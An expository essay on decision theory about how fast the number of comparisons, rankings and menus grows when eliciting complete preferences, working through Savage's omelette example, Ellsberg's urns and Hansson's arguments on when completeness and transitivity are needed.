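# Eliciting complete preferences over very many alternatives, and whether the combinatorial explosion is a real problem

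## What a complete preference relation is and how fast it grows

A preference relation records, for pairs of alternatives, which is at least as good as the other for some agent, such as a shopper, voter, firm or computer program. Textbook theories of rational choice and consumer demand mostly assume that this relation is complete, meaning that for any two alternatives the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. This is easy to believe for five holiday destinations, but harder when the alternatives are combinations of goods, policies or product features. Each added feature multiplies the number of combinations, and soon there are too many for a person to look at, let alone rank. This combinatorial explosion is a standing problem in the study of elicitation, which means finding out an agent's preferences by asking questions or observing choices. Some decision theorists reply that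 nobody needs the full ranking. Whether they are right depends partly on which quantity is growing, because "combinatorial explosion" can refer to several.

### Alternatives, attributes and menus

At a café with a set breakfast, the customer picks coffee or green tea, milk or no milk, and a croissant or toast. Each full order, such as coffee with milk and a croissant, is one alternative. The alternatives are mutually exclusive because a customer gets only one breakfast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) has the same requirement for most uses of the concept. Economists usually compare bundles of goods and most philosophers compare propositions, but the alternatives are counted the same way.

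Drink, milk and pastry are the attributes here, the features whose values make up an alternative. The eight possible orders form a combinatorial domain, the set of all combinations of attribute values. In decision theory, a menu is the set of alternatives available in a particular choice. When the croissants have sold out, the menu has four alternatives.

The basic relation is "at least as good as". If A is at least as good as B but not the other way round, the agent strictly prefers A; if it holds both ways, the two are equally good. Two conditions on the relation matter for everything below:

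- Completeness: for every A and B, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.

A relation that meets both and has no ties is a strict ranking, which is just an ordered list from best to worst.

Completeness can fail for different reasons. Our customer may never have compared black coffee and toast with milky tea and a croissant, though a few seconds' thought would settle it. Other gaps remain however long the person thinks and however many questions we ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. The combinatorial explosion is a problem for the first kind of gap, where the person has an answer or could easily form one,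 but there are too many questions to ask.

Preferences are separable when a person's ranking of the options for each attribute does not depend on the other attributes. Suppose the customer prefers a croissant to toast whatever she is drinking, but takes milk with coffee and never with green tea. Her preferences are not separable, because whether she wants milk depends on the drink. Separable preferences are far easier to elicit.

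### Four numbers

For n alternatives there are at least four things to count.

| Alternatives (n) | Pairs | Strict rankings | Rankings with ties | Menus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 75 | 15 |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 541 | 31 |
| 10 | 45 | 3,628,800 | 102,247,563 | 1,023 |

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n alternatives. There are n! strict rankings (n factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n), because any of the n alternatives can come first, any of the remaining n − 1 second, and so on. There are 2^n − 1 menus, because each alternative is either available or not, and we subtract 1 for the empty menu, which offers no choice.

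Rankings with ties are slightly harder to count. The usual method is to divide the alternatives into groups, with tied alternatives in the same group, and then order the groups. *The Number of Preference Orderings* (Eggleston, 2015) describes this method before offering a recursive one. With three alternatives, there is one way to tie them all. There are three ways to tie exactly two, and each leaves two groups that can go in either order, which gives six rankings. The six strict rankings bring the total to 13.

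A complete preference relation over a plain list of n alternatives requires a number of comparisons that grows quadratically, not exponentially as people sometimes say. Doubling the alternatives roughly quadruples the pairs, and a relation over 1,000 alternatives has 499,500 entries, which is tedious but not astronomical. The number of relations that an agent might have does grow exponentially with n, which makes it hard to guess the right one. The number of menus also grows exponentially, but a ranking determines the choice from every menu (the highest-ranked alternative on offer), so menus need counting one by one only if the agent's choices vary with the menu in a way that no ranking captures. When the alternatives are combinations of attributes, n itself grows exponentially with the number of attributes, since m yes-or-no attributes give 2^m alternatives.

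### How transitivity saves questions

An elicitor can use transitivity to rank alternatives without asking about every pair. If she has already ranked 15 alternatives and wants to place a sixteenth, she first compares it with the eighth. If the new alternative is better, it must also be better than everything ranked below the eighth, so she next compares it with the middle one of the seven that remain. She can always place it with four questions, whereas asking about every pair would take 15. Ranking n alternatives this way takes roughly n log2 n questions, where log2 n is the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1. For 1,024 alternatives, that means at most 9,217 questions instead of 523,776. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (Conitzer, 2014) gives the same order of growth for preferences about which the elicitor knows nothing in advance.

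The saving is possible because transitivity rules out most patterns of answers. Three alternatives form three pairs, which allow eight patterns of strict preference. Six of these are rankings and two are cycles, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Five alternatives allow 1,024 patterns, of which only 120 are rankings.

Transitivity saves questions by filling in answers that nobody gave, but some of those answers can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the classic example of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the last. No one can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so an elicitor who asks only about neighbours will hear "equally good" 999 times and infer that the first cup is as good as the last. Any drinker of unsweetened coffee will deny this. Even if such a drinker is irrational, as a strong tradition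 holds, the elicitor has recorded their preferences incorrectly.

No method that asks yes-or-no questions can do much better than n log2 n if any strict ranking is possible. Each question splits the remaining rankings into two groups, so q answers can distinguish at most 2^q rankings. If 2^q is smaller than n!, at least two rankings produce the same answers, and the elicitor can't tell which one the agent has. So q must be at least log2(n!). For 1,024 alternatives, that is about 8,770 questions, not far below the 9,217 that the halving method needs.

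This floor holds for every kind of yes-or-no question, including odd ones like "is your favourite among these 500?". It applies to the average over all rankings as well as to the worst case. Allowing "equally good" as a third answer changes nothing for an agent who has no ties, since she never gives it. Bigger questions provide more information, and the answer to "put these ten in order" can replace about 22 yes-or-no answers, but this only moves the work of sorting into the agent's head.

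### When alternatives are combinations

The table below shows the growth when alternatives are described by yes-or-no attributes. The answers column gives the minimum number of answers needed, log2(n!), and the time column assumes ten seconds per answer with no breaks. The last column gives the space needed to store the finished ranking in the most efficient code, which is the same minimum counted in bits.

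| Attributes | Alternatives | Pairs | Answers needed | Time | Finished ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 16 | under 3 minutes | 2 bytes |
| 5 | 32 | 496 | 118 | 20 minutes | 15 bytes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | about 8,770 | 1 day | 1.1 kilobytes |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 5.5 × 10^11 | 19.5 million | over 6 years | 2.4 megabytes |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 6.0 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^13 | 13 million years | 5.3 terabytes |
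| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 8.0 × 10^59 | 1.2 × 10^32 | 4 × 10^25 years | 1.6 × 10^31 bytes |

The upper rows agree with what voting researchers say from experience. Lang and Xia (2016), in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, think that asking voters to rank every combination is the best method for up to four or five yes-or-no issues, but hopeless beyond a few dozen alternatives. Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2008), in *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains*, remark that no voter would spend a few hours ranking the combinations of ten issues. At ten seconds an answer, the ranking would actually take about 24 hours.

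For twenty attributes, nobody could answer questions continuously for the six years required, yet the resulting ranking would fit in a file the size of a photograph. (A table of all the pairs would take about 69 gigabytes, so transitivity saves space as well as questions.) At forty attributes, the ranking still fits on a single large hard disk, but the interview would take millions of years. By a hundred attributes, storage is infeasible too, because the ranking would fill nearly a hundred million twenty-terabyte drives for every person alive. The common complaint that nobody could write down such a ranking is therefore true of the bottom row but misleading about the middle ones, where the obstacle is getting the answers.

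The times in the time column are for a person answering the comparisons. A program that could answer a million comparisons a second would finish twenty attributes in about twenty seconds, and forty in about sixteen months. Also, not every combination has to be available. Lang and Xia point out that a committee election usually fixes the size of the committee. With twenty candidates for five seats, there are 15,504 possible committees, not 1.05 million. That is still far too many to rank by hand, and attributes with more than two values increase the number of combinations. Ten attributes with five values each give almost ten million.

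### Why no language is short for every ranking

If the full list is too long, one option is to use a compact representation, which is a much shorter rule or formula from which one can work out the comparisons. Ideally its length would be polynomial in m, the number of attributes, so that it is bounded by a fixed power such as m^2 or m^3 instead of growing with 2^m.

Another counting argument shows that no language can do this for every ranking. There are (2^m)! strict rankings of 2^m alternatives, and each needs its own expression. A language of binary strings has fewer than 2^(L + 1) expressions of length L or less, so the longest expression must have about log2((2^m)!) bits. If n = 2^m, at least half of the factors in n! are n/2 or larger, so n! is at least (n/2)^(n/2). Taking logarithms gives at least 2^(m − 1) × (m − 1) bits, and a closer estimate is 2^m × (m − 1.44). The length is therefore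 exponential in m and eventually exceeds any polynomial.

Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, state this limit, but their upper bound on the number of rankings, 2^(2^m) for m attributes, is too low. Three attributes give 8! = 40,320 rankings, while the bound is only 2^8 = 256, and the gap widens as m grows. The error does not affect their conclusion, since more rankings are only harder for the languages to express. Lang and Xia make the same argument with the correct expression, log((2^p)!) for p attributes.

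Nearly all rankings need long descriptions. In any language, fewer than one ranking in a million has an expression even 21 bits shorter than the floor, because there are too few short strings. For ten attributes the floor is about 8,770 bits, so 21 bits is a saving of only about a quarter of one per cent.

The argument does not establish that people's actual preferences are incompressible. It counts all rankings equally, and most of the (2^m)! rankings have no pattern. One might put black coffee with toast first and the same breakfast with milk added 700th. As Lang and Xia describe it, a language designer must choose between a language that can express every ranking but sometimes needs enormously long descriptions, and one whose descriptions are always short but that leaves some rankings out. Which rankings the second kind leaves out, and whether anyone holds them, is an empirical question.

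### Two replies

One reply to the explosion is that most comparisons are never needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that in many everyday cases "we do not have, and do not need, complete preferences". An agent who only wants the best item on a menu of n can find it with a knockout tournament of n − 1 comparisons, without ranking the rest. This helps a great deal when menus are small, but less when the menu is the whole combinatorial domain. Finding the best alternative then takes 2^m − 1 comparisons, which for twenty attributes would mean about four months of answering without a break. The reply also requires a way to tell, before asking, which comparisons are decision-relevant, meaning that the answer could change what the agent chooses in a decision she may face.

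The other reply is that a short rule can generate the comparisons, which can reduce the number of questions much further. Conitzer studies single-peaked preferences, in which the alternatives lie along a line (sizes of a budget, say) and the agent likes them less the further they are from her favourite on either side. There are only 2^(n − 1) such rankings of n alternatives, because the worst must be at one end of the line, the next worst at one end of what is left, and so on. The elicitor then needs only a number of questions proportional to n. If the agent ranks budgets by their distance from her ideal figure, the number falls to the order of log n. Each pair of budgets has a midpoint, and the elicitor learns from her answer about the pair which side of it her ideal is on. With 1,024 budgets there are 523,776 pairs, so the midpoints cut the line into at most 523,777 intervals, and 19 well-chosen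 questions can locate the right one, which settles every pair.

All of that rests on the assumption that she ranks by distance. For combinations, the most useful assumption would be separability, under which m questions are enough to find the best value of every attribute and so the best combination. But separable rankings are rare. They make up 8 of the 24 strict rankings with two yes-or-no attributes, 384 of 40,320 with three, and about one in 780,000 with four. Hodge and TerHaar (2008), in *Classifying interdependence in multidimensional binary preferences*, proved that the probability that a random ranking is completely nonseparable approaches 1 as attributes multiply. In such a ranking, there is no group of attributes that the agent can rank independently of the rest. People do not draw their preferences at random, so this result alone is weak evidence about them. Better evidence comes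 from the kinds of case that Lang and Xia list, such as a voter with a fixed budget, whose support for one project depends on which others pass.

Some rules, such as conditional preference networks, allow for some dependence between attributes, but they are longer. A rule that is too short can get even ordinary choices wrong. Suppose the café gives each item on the breakfast form a fixed number of points and ranks orders by their total. Our customer usually drinks coffee, so milk scores well. When the coffee machine breaks, she gets green tea with milk she doesn't want, because the points for milk don't depend on the drink.

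## Savage's omelette, where three available acts require a ranking of thirty-six

A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette. The sixth, still in its shell, may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it first, or throw it away. The statistician Leonard Savage used this example in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where he derived a person's probabilities and utilities (numbers for how much she values things) from her preferences alone.

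Savage divides a decision into states, consequences and acts. The states are the ways the world might be, which the agent cannot control. Here, the egg is either good or rotten. The consequences are whatever she cares about. Her act determines which consequence she gets in each state.

| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
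| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

Each of the six cells holds a different consequence.

### Thirty-six acts

The cook has three acts to choose from and can find the best with two comparisons. For Savage, however, any assignment of consequences to states is an act, so six consequences and two states give 6^2 = 36 acts. Savage built this assumption into his definitions, but Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, lists it as an extra postulate because so much depends on it, using John Broome's name for it, "rectangular field". Completeness then applies to all 36 acts, which form 630 pairs. If any strict ranking is possible, an elicitor needs at least 139 yes-or-no questions to find the right one.

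Here is one of the other 33 acts:

- If the sixth egg is good: no omelette, and five good eggs destroyed.
- If the sixth egg is rotten: a six-egg omelette.

The cook cannot make a six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is rotten, because only five eggs are good. For the same reason, a rotten egg rules out a six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash and a five-egg omelette with a good egg destroyed. Half of the 36 acts assign one of these three consequences to the rotten state, so nobody could perform them, and 477 of the 630 pairs of acts include at least one of them.

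Some of the unavailable acts are more sensible. One gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a plain five-egg omelette if it is rotten. The cook would get this if a neighbour could tell a rotten egg without breaking it. Comparing that act with breaking the egg into a saucer would help the cook decide whether to ask the neighbour, so a comparison can matter even if one of the acts is not currently available.

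It is unclear what it means to prefer one impossible act to another. According to Savage, a person who prefers f to g would choose f if she had to choose and these were the only acts available. Nobody can set up that choice if f is impossible. Bradley treats a preference as a judgement about which of two things is better, combined with a disposition to choose it, and he allows preferences about things that nobody gets to choose, such as whether one's grandchildren have happy lives. On his view, the cook can rank all 36 acts, but she will never act on most of the ranking.

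### What the unavailable acts are for

Savage needs the extra acts to separate what the cook believes from what she wants. He starts with constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. If she prefers "a five-egg omelette whatever the egg is like" to "no omelette whatever the egg is like", she values the five-egg omelette more. Her ranking of the six constant acts therefore gives her ranking of the six consequences.

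Breaking the egg into the bowl is in effect a bet that the egg is good, with a six-egg omelette as the prize and no omelette as the penalty. The impossible act listed above is the opposite bet, with the same prize if the egg is rotten and the same penalty if it is good. If she prefers the bowl, it follows in the theory that she thinks the egg is more likely to be good than rotten. Under one of Savage's axioms, her preference must stay the same if the prize and penalty change, so long as the prize is better than the penalty.

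This only shows whether the probability of a good egg is above or below one half. To get a number, the elicitor can compare the egg with ten tosses of a coin that the cook believes to be fair. The tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and the elicitor can ask whether she would rather win a prize if the egg is good or if one of, say, 700 listed sequences comes up. Ten such questions can narrow her probability to an interval of width 1/1,024. Savage gets an exact number by requiring ever finer divisions of this kind. Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, points out that the axioms imply infinitely many states, although they need only two consequences. So the two-state omelette is too small for Savage's theorem, which requires more than 36 acts.

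The utilities come last. Give the best consequence (a six-egg omelette) the value 1 and the worst (no omelette) the value 0. The cook values a plain five-egg omelette at 0.8 if she is indifferent between having it for certain and an 80% chance of the best consequence with a 20% chance of the worst. Suppose the other values come out as follows, and let p be her probability that the egg is good:

| | Good | Rotten | Expected utility |
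|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 1 | 0 | p |
| Saucer | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 + 0.2p |
| Throw away | 0.78 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.02p |

She should use the bowl if p is above about 0.94, the saucer if p is between about 0.23 and 0.94, and throw the egg away if p is below about 0.23. She only needs to know which of these ranges p falls in.

Under expected utility, one probability and four utilities (the best and worst are fixed at 1 and 0) determine the ranking of all 36 acts. Adding the ten coin tosses raises the number of states to 2,048 and the number of acts to 6^2048, which has 1,594 digits. Fifty questions, ten for each of the five numbers, are still enough to measure them to about a thousandth. So if the cook satisfies Savage's axioms, the extra acts create very little work for an elicitor.

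The cook's preferences among the three available acts do not determine these numbers. If she chooses the saucer, she might think the egg 95% likely to be good but hate to lose the other five, or she might think it only 5% likely to be good but hardly mind washing a saucer. Across the three acts, each consequence appears in only one state, so an elicitor can always offset a change in the probability by changing the utilities. The constant acts and bets rule this out by putting the same consequences in both states. The theorem needs them to give the cook a unique probability, but she can make her omelette without one because she only has to know that she prefers the saucer.

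### Pairs that nobody could face

Broome distinguishes practical preferences, which are between options a person could face together, from non-practical ones. The cook's present choice involves only three of the 630 pairs in the omelette problem. Broome's own example shows a drawback of requiring completeness only for practical pairs, though that restriction would be natural.

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells the example of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. Offered a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he picks mountaineering, because staying at home would look cowardly. His preferences are circular, which violates transitivity. Maurice can reply that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different option from staying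 at home when he could have gone mountaineering.

Suppose Maurice can describe each option by what he turned down for it. His three options become six alternatives, which form 15 pairs. Only three of those pairs are practical: home or Rome, Rome or mountaineering, and mountaineering or home. Each alternative belongs to only one of these three pairs, so his preferences between them cannot form a circle, and transitivity does not constrain them. Broome concludes that anyone who criticises preferences only for inconsistency, and accepts redescriptions like Maurice's, must agree that "rationality does not constrain practical preferences".

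Asking about non-practical pairs is one way to restore the constraint. Dreier, another philosopher, would ask Maurice to compare staying at home when Rome was on offer with going mountaineering. Mamou objects that this asks people to make comparisons they can never face, and that their answers may have nothing to do with why they chose as they did. He would prefer a separate theory of which descriptions of a problem are acceptable, which decision theory would then take as given. This seems the better approach, but nobody has yet supplied the theory, and without it the non-practical comparisons are still needed. The cook's case is easier than Maurice's because her three acts are all available at once, so her preferences among them can still be shown to be cyclic.

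### States made out of acts

The cook's table is small because she knows about eggs. For an agent who doesn't know what her acts might lead to, economists have a standard way of building a table. They let each state specify the outcome of every act, so that a state is a function from acts to outcomes. Two acts and two outcomes give 2^2 = 4 states. An act in Savage's sense is then any function from those four states to the two outcomes, which makes 2^4 = 16 conceivable acts, although only two are available. If we treated the omelette this way, three acts and six consequences would give 216 states, all but two of which are ruled out by ordinary knowledge about eggs. Without that knowledge, the number of conceivable acts would have 169 digits.

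Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, work through a slightly different case, Daniel Ellsberg's two-urn experiment. The known urn has 50 black and 50 red balls, and the unknown urn has 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. The agent picks an urn and a colour, and wins if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. A state gives the colour that each urn would yield, so there are again four states and 16 conceivable acts, but four bets are available. They describe the set of conceivable acts as larger "by two orders of magnitude", which must mean two rounds of exponentiation, since 16 is only four times 4.

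Many people prefer either bet on the known urn to either bet on the unknown one. No probability for the unknown urn can explain this, since red and black can't both be less than 50% likely. The preference also violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, changing those shared outcomes should not change which act is preferred. Listing the states as black-black, black-red, red-black and red-red, with the known urn first, and writing 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

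- Black from the known urn is (1, 1, 0, 0), and red from the unknown urn is (0, 1, 0, 1).
- The two bets agree in the middle states, where both have (1, 0).
- Replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) in both turns the first bet into black from the unknown urn, (1, 0, 1, 0), and the second into red from the known urn, (0, 0, 1, 1).

Someone who prefers the known urn therefore reverses her preference when only the shared outcomes have changed.

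Gilboa and colleagues find the principle less compelling here than in problems where the states come with the story. The agent bets on one urn and sees one ball, so she never learns which state obtained, or whether the event in the argument, "one urn would yield black and the other red", happened. They contrast this with another of Ellsberg's experiments, with a single urn and three colours, which has only eight acts, so a person can imagine and rank them all. The complaint about imagining acts is weaker than the one about events, because all four bets in the argument are available and the twelve unavailable acts play no part in the violation. The argument depends on the constructed table only for the strange event.

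The unavailable acts matter more to completeness. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Rationality of Belief* that most of the choices in such a table are unobservable even in principle. They also contrast completeness with the other axioms. An agent can use transitivity and the sure-thing principle to derive some preferences from others, whereas completeness requires her to rank every pair of acts but doesn't help her do so.

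She could choose a probability and a utility function first and calculate all her answers from them, much as the fifty questions did for the cook. Gilboa and colleagues know of no other procedure that is guaranteed to satisfy the axioms. But the theorem was supposed to derive her probabilities from her preferences, and this does the reverse. The short formula solves the problem of storing the ranking, but it doesn't help someone who has no idea what probability to put into it. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, Bob faces decisions that depend on whether there is a nuclear war in Asia in the next five years, and he cannot say what he prefers until he has judged how likely the war is.

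### Looking before leaping

Savage knew that nobody could rank every act in a fully detailed world. He contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to the limit, the first would have a person choose a single policy for her whole life, covering everything that might happen, before doing anything else. Savage thought this ridiculous, and added that nobody could plan even a picnic that way. He proposed applying the theory to "small worlds", which leave out most distinctions and are simple enough for a person to follow the first proverb.

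The omelette is a small world, since the table leaves out who is coming to breakfast and how old the other eggs are. A more detailed table might rank the cook's three acts differently, depending on the numbers in the small table's cells. Suppose the detailed table also includes whether the other five eggs are fresh or stale. Each cell in the small table should then hold the average of its fresh and stale values, weighted by how likely each is given the state of the sixth egg. With these averages, the two tables give exactly the same ranking, provided that the cook's choice does not affect the probabilities.

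This always works for the three available acts because each consequence is in only one cell, so we can give it any value. It can fail for the 36 acts because every consequence occurs in both states and must have the same utility in each. For example, a rotten sixth egg suggests that the others are stale too, so a five-egg omelette is worth less when the sixth egg is rotten than when it is good, and no single utility is right for both states.

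An elicitor who relies on constant acts can then misrank the available acts as well. Suppose the cook imagines fresh eggs and values "five-egg omelette, saucer to wash" at 0.75, but the omelette she would actually get after finding a rotten egg is worth only 0.5 on average. If she is 93% sure that the egg is good, the saucer has an expected utility of 0.936 using the first value, compared with 0.93 for the bowl. Using the second value, the saucer's expected utility is about 0.92, so the bowl is better.

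Bradley finds the same problem in a decision about health insurance. A table of incomes is not enough, because money may be worth more, or less, to someone who is ill. Being insured may also make people less careful, in which case the act changes the probability of the state. The agent can fix the table by describing her consequences and states in more detail, including what help she would get from friends, family and public services, but then her world is no longer small. Savage admitted that a small world could satisfy all his axioms and still give the wrong probabilities. He thought this unlikely in practice, but he had no usable test for it.

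Leaving out detail can also change what people believe. In an example of Dietrich's, someone thinks war between two countries is likely, but finds each country's attacking the other implausible when considering the two attacks separately. His axioms limit such changes, because events unaffected by the new description keep the ratios of their probabilities. A coarse world may also be unable to represent some acts, such as a bet on a coin toss if it does not distinguish heads from tails.

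Glenn Shafer's more basic objection, in *Savage Revisited* (1986), is that people do not already have preferences between imaginary acts and must construct them by thinking about probabilities and values. He also argues that there may be no level of detail at which a consequence has a fixed value, since even a six-egg omelette is good or bad depending on what happens next. James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), objects that a small-world decision is only as good as its agreement with the detailed decision it stands for, and that Savage's theory does not ensure this agreement.

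Joyce prefers a theory like the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's, in which the agent ranks propositions and the level of detail makes no difference. The desirability of "I stay at home" is the average of the desirabilities of the ways it could come true, weighted by how probable each is if she stays at home. Splitting the proposition more finely leaves the average unchanged, as long as her finer judgements cohere with her coarse ones. Jeffrey's theory needs no constant acts, but the agent's preferences will usually fit more than one probability function.

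### Starting from the choices described

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) think it absurd to assume that people facing complicated decisions could state a complete preference relation over all the alternatives. They start with the choices as people describe them. An object of choice is an instruction such as "if the egg is rotten, throw it away, otherwise break it into the bowl", and the condition is called a test. Their theorem derives the states and outcomes, which Savage takes as given.

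With one test and her three actions, the cook has nine different instructions, forming 36 pairs instead of 630. None of them promises a six-egg omelette from five good eggs. She would need to recognise a rotten egg to carry out the six conditional ones, but she doesn't have to rank even these. The theorem requires preferences only over a chosen subset of instructions, which could be just the three actions she can take now. (Robert Aumann, whose doubts about hypothetical choices come up in the next section, also rejected completeness as a requirement of rationality.)

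When her preferences over the subset are incomplete, the theorem may give several probability functions or several utility functions instead of one of each. She then prefers one instruction to another when it has higher expected utility under every admissible pair of probability and utility functions.

Without Savage's extra acts, the agent's preferences may not determine a unique probability. Blume and colleagues give an example with one test t and two actions, a and b. The agent likes a best and b least, and she prefers "if t then a, otherwise b" to "if t then b, otherwise a". If a and b lead to the same two outcomes whether or not t is true, this preference shows that she thinks t more likely than not, but any probability above one half fits. If the outcomes depend on t, as they do for the cook, the preference does not show even that, because the cook would rather throw away a rotten egg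 and use a good one than do the reverse, however likely she thinks it is that the egg is good.

The growth is also still exponential. With n tests there are 2^n ways for them to come out true or false, and it can be computationally hard to decide whether a given combination is consistent with everything the agent believes. She avoids most of this only if her subset is small.

The advantage is that the states reflect how she understands the problem. Blume and colleagues apply this to an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the outcomes were given as survival figures, 18% preferred radiation, and when the same outcomes were given as deaths, 44% did. In their framework, "68 of 100 are alive after a year" and "32 of 100 are dead after a year" are separate tests until the person connects them. In Savage's framework, as usually applied, both descriptions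 would belong to the same state from the start.

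## Choosing one of five objects, and being ready for any choice among them

The cook could leave most of Savage's acts unranked because she would never perform them, but some comparisons are unnecessary even when every object is available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff gives the example of a person choosing one of five objects, A, B, C, D and E. If she knows she prefers A to each of the others, she can take it without ranking the rest. Five objects form ten pairs, and only the four containing A matter to her choice. Her preferences over the other six pairs could be missing, or even circular (B over C, C over D, D over B), and she would still be right to take A.

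### One choice

Hansson's *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference* (1996) builds a general argument on this kind of case. It starts from two principles: the logic of preference should come from the cases in which preferences guide choices, and an agent should not spend excessive resources on comparisons. What rationality requires of her preferences then depends on the resources that comparisons take. For a single decision, it requires much less than completeness and transitivity.

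Hansson (2001) returned to the minimal requirements in *The Structure of Values and Norms*, and his reviewers explain them with the example of buying tomato ketchup. In Grüne-Yanoff's review (2004), a shopper who prefers brand A to both B and C gains nothing today by comparing B with C, but the comparison may be worth making if she expects A to be unavailable at some point. Suppose she buys a bottle a week, A is missing one week in twenty, and the better of B and C is worth 40 cents more to her than the other. If she picks between them at random whenever A is missing, she loses 20 cents on average each time, or about 50 cents a year, which is less than she would spend on a bottle of each to find out which she prefers.

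Grüne-Yanoff sees a danger of infinite regress here. Only the shopper can say what a finer ranking is worth to her, so to decide how finely to rank the ketchup, she needs a further ranking of the drawbacks and benefits of doing so. The standards for that ranking would need the same justification. This is a fair objection to the argument as a foundation for rationality, but in practice a rough upper limit on what a finer ranking is worth is often enough. If she is sure that no ketchup is worth a dollar more to her than any other, she loses at most $2.60 a year by not comparing B with C.

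The review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes a shopper who has tried three of ten brands and buys her favourite of the three. On Hansson's view, her incomplete ranking is good enough, because tasting more brands is unlikely to be worth it. He may be right, but unlike the person choosing A from five objects, she risks missing something better. If she picked the three brands at random, there is a 70% chance that the one she would like best is among the seven she hasn't tried.

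A person may leave out a comparison because it can't change her choice, or because it could but isn't worth the effort. A shopper facing thousands of combinations, most of which she has never considered, relies mostly on the second reason.

### When objects can be withdrawn

Completeness and transitivity both return, Hansson argues, if the same preference relation must also be able to guide choice after any restriction of the menu. The proof for completeness is short:

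- Take any two objects, X and Y. Everything else might be withdrawn, leaving only these two on the menu.
- To guide the choice between them, her preferences must rank X against Y. So they must rank every pair.

Transitivity takes slightly longer to show. Suppose that X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, but Z is better than X. If she also strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, the menu of all three has no best object. If instead X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, she can still choose Y or Z from the three, since nothing there is better than either. (Cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, have this pattern.) To rule this out, we need one more condition, that anything exactly as good as a best object is also best. Y is best and X ties with Y, so X would have to be best too, but Z is better than X. The same condition rules out the cases where only one of the two comparisons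 is a tie.

Most people don't need to be ready for every menu, so it is useful to know how many questions the intermediate goals require. The table gives the worst-case number of questions when each one compares two objects and preferences are a strict ranking.

| She must be able to choose from | Five objects | 1,024 objects |
|---|---|---|
| the full menu | 4 | 1,023 |
| the menu with any one object missing | 6 | 1,032 |
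| the menu with any two missing | 7 | 1,041 |
| the menu with any ten missing | – | at most 1,113 |
| any menu at all | 7 | at least 8,770 |

Finding the best of n objects takes n − 1 questions because every other object must lose at least once, and each question has only one loser. To be ready for one withdrawal, she also needs to know the runner-up. In a knockout among 1,024 objects, the winner beats ten others. The runner-up can have lost only to the winner, so it must be one of those ten, and she can find it with nine more questions. Each further withdrawal takes at most another nine questions, because she only has to replay the matches that the withdrawn object won.

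Finding the best and runner-up of five objects takes at least six questions. Whichever object is best, she must still find the best of the other four. That takes at least three comparisons, each of which could go either way, so there are at least eight possible records of answers for each winner. With five possible winners, there are at least 40 records, but five questions can produce only 32. By the same reasoning, finding the top three in order requires at least 80 records. Six questions can produce only 64, so at least seven are needed.

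Seven questions are enough to rank all five objects, although the halving method from earlier can take eight. The first two questions compare A with B and C with D, and the third compares the two winners. If the answers put A above C, C above D, and B somewhere below A, two more questions place E in the chain of A, C and D, and another two place B among the objects below A.

With five objects, then, being ready for any two withdrawals takes as many questions as the full ranking. The small example hides how different the two become on a large menu. At ten seconds an answer, finding the best of 1,024 objects takes nearly three hours, readiness for ten withdrawals takes at most another quarter of an hour, and the full ranking takes more than a day. (A ballot on which voters rank only their top few candidates relies on the same saving.)

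These numbers measure the work of someone who has to discover her preferences by comparing objects in pairs. If she already knows her favourite of 1,024, she can name it, or an elicitor can find it with ten questions of the form "is it one of these?". The knockout also relies on transitivity. An agent who satisfies only the weak requirements for a single choice would have to compare the winner directly with every object it had not already been compared with.

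How many withdrawals to prepare for depends on how often they happen. Suppose each of the five objects is unavailable one day in ten, independently of the others. At least one of her top two is available on 99% of days. Her ranking of the bottom two matters only when they are the only two available, which happens about once in 1,235 days. But shortages often come together. If one supplier makes her top three, a single strike could leave her with only the bottom two, which she never expected to have to compare.

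### When preferences change with the menu

All of this assumes that if A is better than B on one menu, it is better on every menu. The economist Amartya Sen gave examples where this fails. A polite guest won't take the last apple from a bowl, but will take one if there are two. Someone who would accept an invitation to tea would go home if the host offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because he learns something about the host from the extra option.

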